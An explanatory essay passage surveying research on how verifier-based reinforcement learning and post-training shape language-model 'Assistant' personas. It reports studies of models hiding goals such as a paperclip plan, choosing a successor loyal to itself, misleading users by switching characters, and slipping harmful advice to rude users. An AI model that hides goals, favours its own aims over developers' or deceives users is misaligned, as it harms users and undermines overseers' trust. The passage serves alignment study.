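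A proof checker tests each step against the rules of logic, so its score doesn't depend on how people write or what they expect. It will accept a valid proof that no mathematician would have thought of, and reject an invalid one even if every mathematician would believe it. The reward therefore doesn't level off at human ability. Rules also decide who wins at chess, shogi and Go, and Marks and colleagues point to networks that reached superhuman performance in these games after starting from random parameters and seeing no human games.

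Training with a checker is instead limited by what the checker can test. Somebody has to supply problems with checkable answers, and incomplete unit tests will reward programs that pass without solving the problem. To score style or clarity, developers may add a learned judge, which brings human expectations back into the score.

The check usually covers only the final answer, not the reasoning the model writes first. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two things people might want from that reasoning. One is that the answer depends on it, which researchers can test by cutting the reasoning short and seeing whether the answer changes. The other is that the steps are explicit enough to lead an outside checker to the same answer. According to the paper, rewarding correct answers guarantees neither. For example, a model could settle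 on an answer immediately and then write reasoning that doesn't affect it.

### Whether the ability was already there

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the training program has nothing to reinforce. The model has to produce a solution by chance before training can make it more common. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), this is one reason some researchers think training on checks only brings out abilities a model gained from prediction.

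*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues the opposite, that training on easier parts of a problem can produce long solutions the base model lacked. A base model that gets each step right half the time will solve a thirty-step problem about once in a billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raised its success rate to 95% per step, it would solve the thirty-step problem about 21% of the time, even without ever having been rewarded for a solution that long.

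Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition. The base model could already do every step, but a system that needs a billion attempts to solve a problem is impractical. In principle, researchers could give a base model a huge number of attempts at the problems its trained version solves. If it never solved some of them, that would be evidence of a new ability. They would also have to check the reasoning, since a lucky guess can produce a correct number.

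Marks and colleagues describe a case that easily fits the view that training brings out existing ability. A base model has read both good and bad code, and it often writes bad code because bad code is common. Training can then get it to write good code using skills it already has. They also cite conflicting experiments. In one, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their original training text. In another, small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn the skill from scratch. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, started with a base model and reinforced whichever reasoning patterns worked, without programming them in. That result could support either the view that training brings out existing ability or the view that it teaches new ability.

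How well the simulator idea fits current models depends partly on whether later training brings out abilities they already had or teaches them new ones. If it mostly brings out old abilities, a model's best proof is still something it could have written, very rarely, while continuing human text. The more a model learns from having its answers checked, the less its original training explains what it can do.

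### The assistant as a selected character

A post-trained model may still be simulating a character when it talks to someone. nostalgebraist (2025) takes this view of chatbots in *the void* and argues that developers left the character badly underwritten. Readers discussed how little the original descriptions of the assistant contained, and how little its sample conversations sounded like one person. One commenter thought Claude might be an exception, because Anthropic gives it a much fuller description and trains it to be consistent with that description.

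In their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. They use this to explain why training a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests can lead it to express a wish to harm people. Suppose the model initially assigns a 90% chance that the Assistant is competent and honest, a 9% chance that it is careless and a 1% chance that it is malicious. If these characters would write insecure code 1%, 20% and 80% of the time, respectively, a single example raises the chance that the Assistant is malicious from 1% to about 23%. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three would probably have supplied it, so the example would be only weak evidence about the Assistant's character. In experiments, adding such a request to the training prompts prevented the wider change in behaviour.

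The Assistant also takes on traits that people expect from machines in stories. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reply with private thoughts about hiding a secret goal, the model continued them with a plan to make paperclips. Paperclips are a standard example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this goal. The model seems to have drawn the goal from human writing about what an AI would hide.

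Marks and colleagues also compare several views of what is behind the Assistant character. On one view, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. On the opposite view, it is an alien agent wearing the Assistant as a mask. A position in between allows for a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks. For example, if developers trained a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play a character who lies. It could also mislead the user without any character lying, by switching to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up.

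Some evidence counts against treating a post-trained model as a pure predictor. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. Heads meant the Assistant would get a probability problem, and tails meant it would have to help poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, the base model typically gave the two results about equal chances. A pure predictor should not favour heads, so the Assistant's preferences had apparently affected what the model wrote for the user.

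Post-trained models can also recognise their own text, while base models can't. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) interprets this as recognition of the Assistant's writing. That fits the idea that post-training selects a character, but it also suggests that post-training gives this character a status that no character has in a base model.

### Whether agents trained on rewards still fit

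An agent that spends hours writing and testing code may have been trained heavily on automatic checks. *How does reinforcement learning affect models*, a short essay, argues that such training, once strong enough, does more than select a character from human writing. The model's reasoning can become hard for people to read and may not reflect how it reached its answer, whereas a selected character's reasoning should stay broadly human. The essay accepts that weak training may still look like selecting a character, and does not settle where the change happens.

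*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* also argues that the idea is incomplete. In the comments, its defender describes how checking a model's attempts at a problem could favour parts of the network that don't imitate people. Suppose the attempts range from the level of a clever person to a level nobody has reached. The parts that learned to predict human writers should contribute more to the human-level attempts, because the training text is full of writing at that level. If the better attempts pass the checks more often, training will weaken those parts relative to whatever produced the better reasoning.

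A commenter on *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts much of this but expects rewards for good mathematics to also strengthen human traits such as diligence. The commenter expects the new machinery to be mostly about mathematics and not to give the model goals of its own. They worry more that single-minded reasoning will lead the model to act like the single-minded machines in fiction, such as the paperclip maximizer.

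Neither side tested its account of what happens inside the network. Marks and colleagues say they had no sense that their model predicted assistants' behaviour less well in 2025, although post-training grew substantially that year. They still think much more post-training could produce aims that don't belong to any character.

### Whether writing about bad AI makes AI worse

If an assistant draws on what people have written about AI, stories and warnings about dangerous machines might help create such machines. One commenter interprets nostalgebraist's essay as saying that many characters would behave well throughout post-training, including some who are only pretending, and that text about misaligned AI affects which of them the model ends up with. Evan Hubinger, commenting as evhub, agreed with nearly everything in the essay but doubted that discussing future alignment problems has a substantial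 effect.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One model trained on ordinary web text. Another trained on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, along with hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

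The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two options. In one scenario, the assistant designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in some of the questions but not the others. The models chose the misaligned option this often:

| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Situations not covered |
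|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents about misaligned AI had a small effect, which disappeared in situations they didn't cover. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so scores of 45% and 51% don't indicate a strong tendency to misbehave. The filtered model's results are better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm, although the filter also removed a lot of harmless material. Good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to new situations.

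Some of this survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on extra text about misaligned AI also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. Some models given such text only late in training still behaved worse than the ordinary model after post-training.

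The results describe what fairly weak models choose in short quizzes, and the post-training didn't include automatic checks. Other language models wrote the artificial documents, so the expectations the tested models absorbed were only partly human.

Training on stories that contain no AI can also change how an assistant behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, the adviser responded to an insult by slipping in harmful suggestions while remaining friendly. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users in 0.9% of conversations.

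The researchers think this may conflict with the persona selection model, because the Assistant had only written stories on request, which shouldn't be evidence that it holds grudges. However, it picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled it, such as helpful ones, than from dismissive ones, so thinking of the Assistant as a character still helps predict what it will learn.

Stories may do less to shape a superhuman model. One commenter on *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* noted that fiction already contains kind superintelligences, such as those that run Iain M. Banks's Culture. The reply was that a human novelist wrote their lines, so the books contain no superhuman thinking for a model to learn from. If a model learned to think that well from later training that rewards outputs for passing checks, the ability might depend on parts of the network that have little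 to do with the characters in the books.
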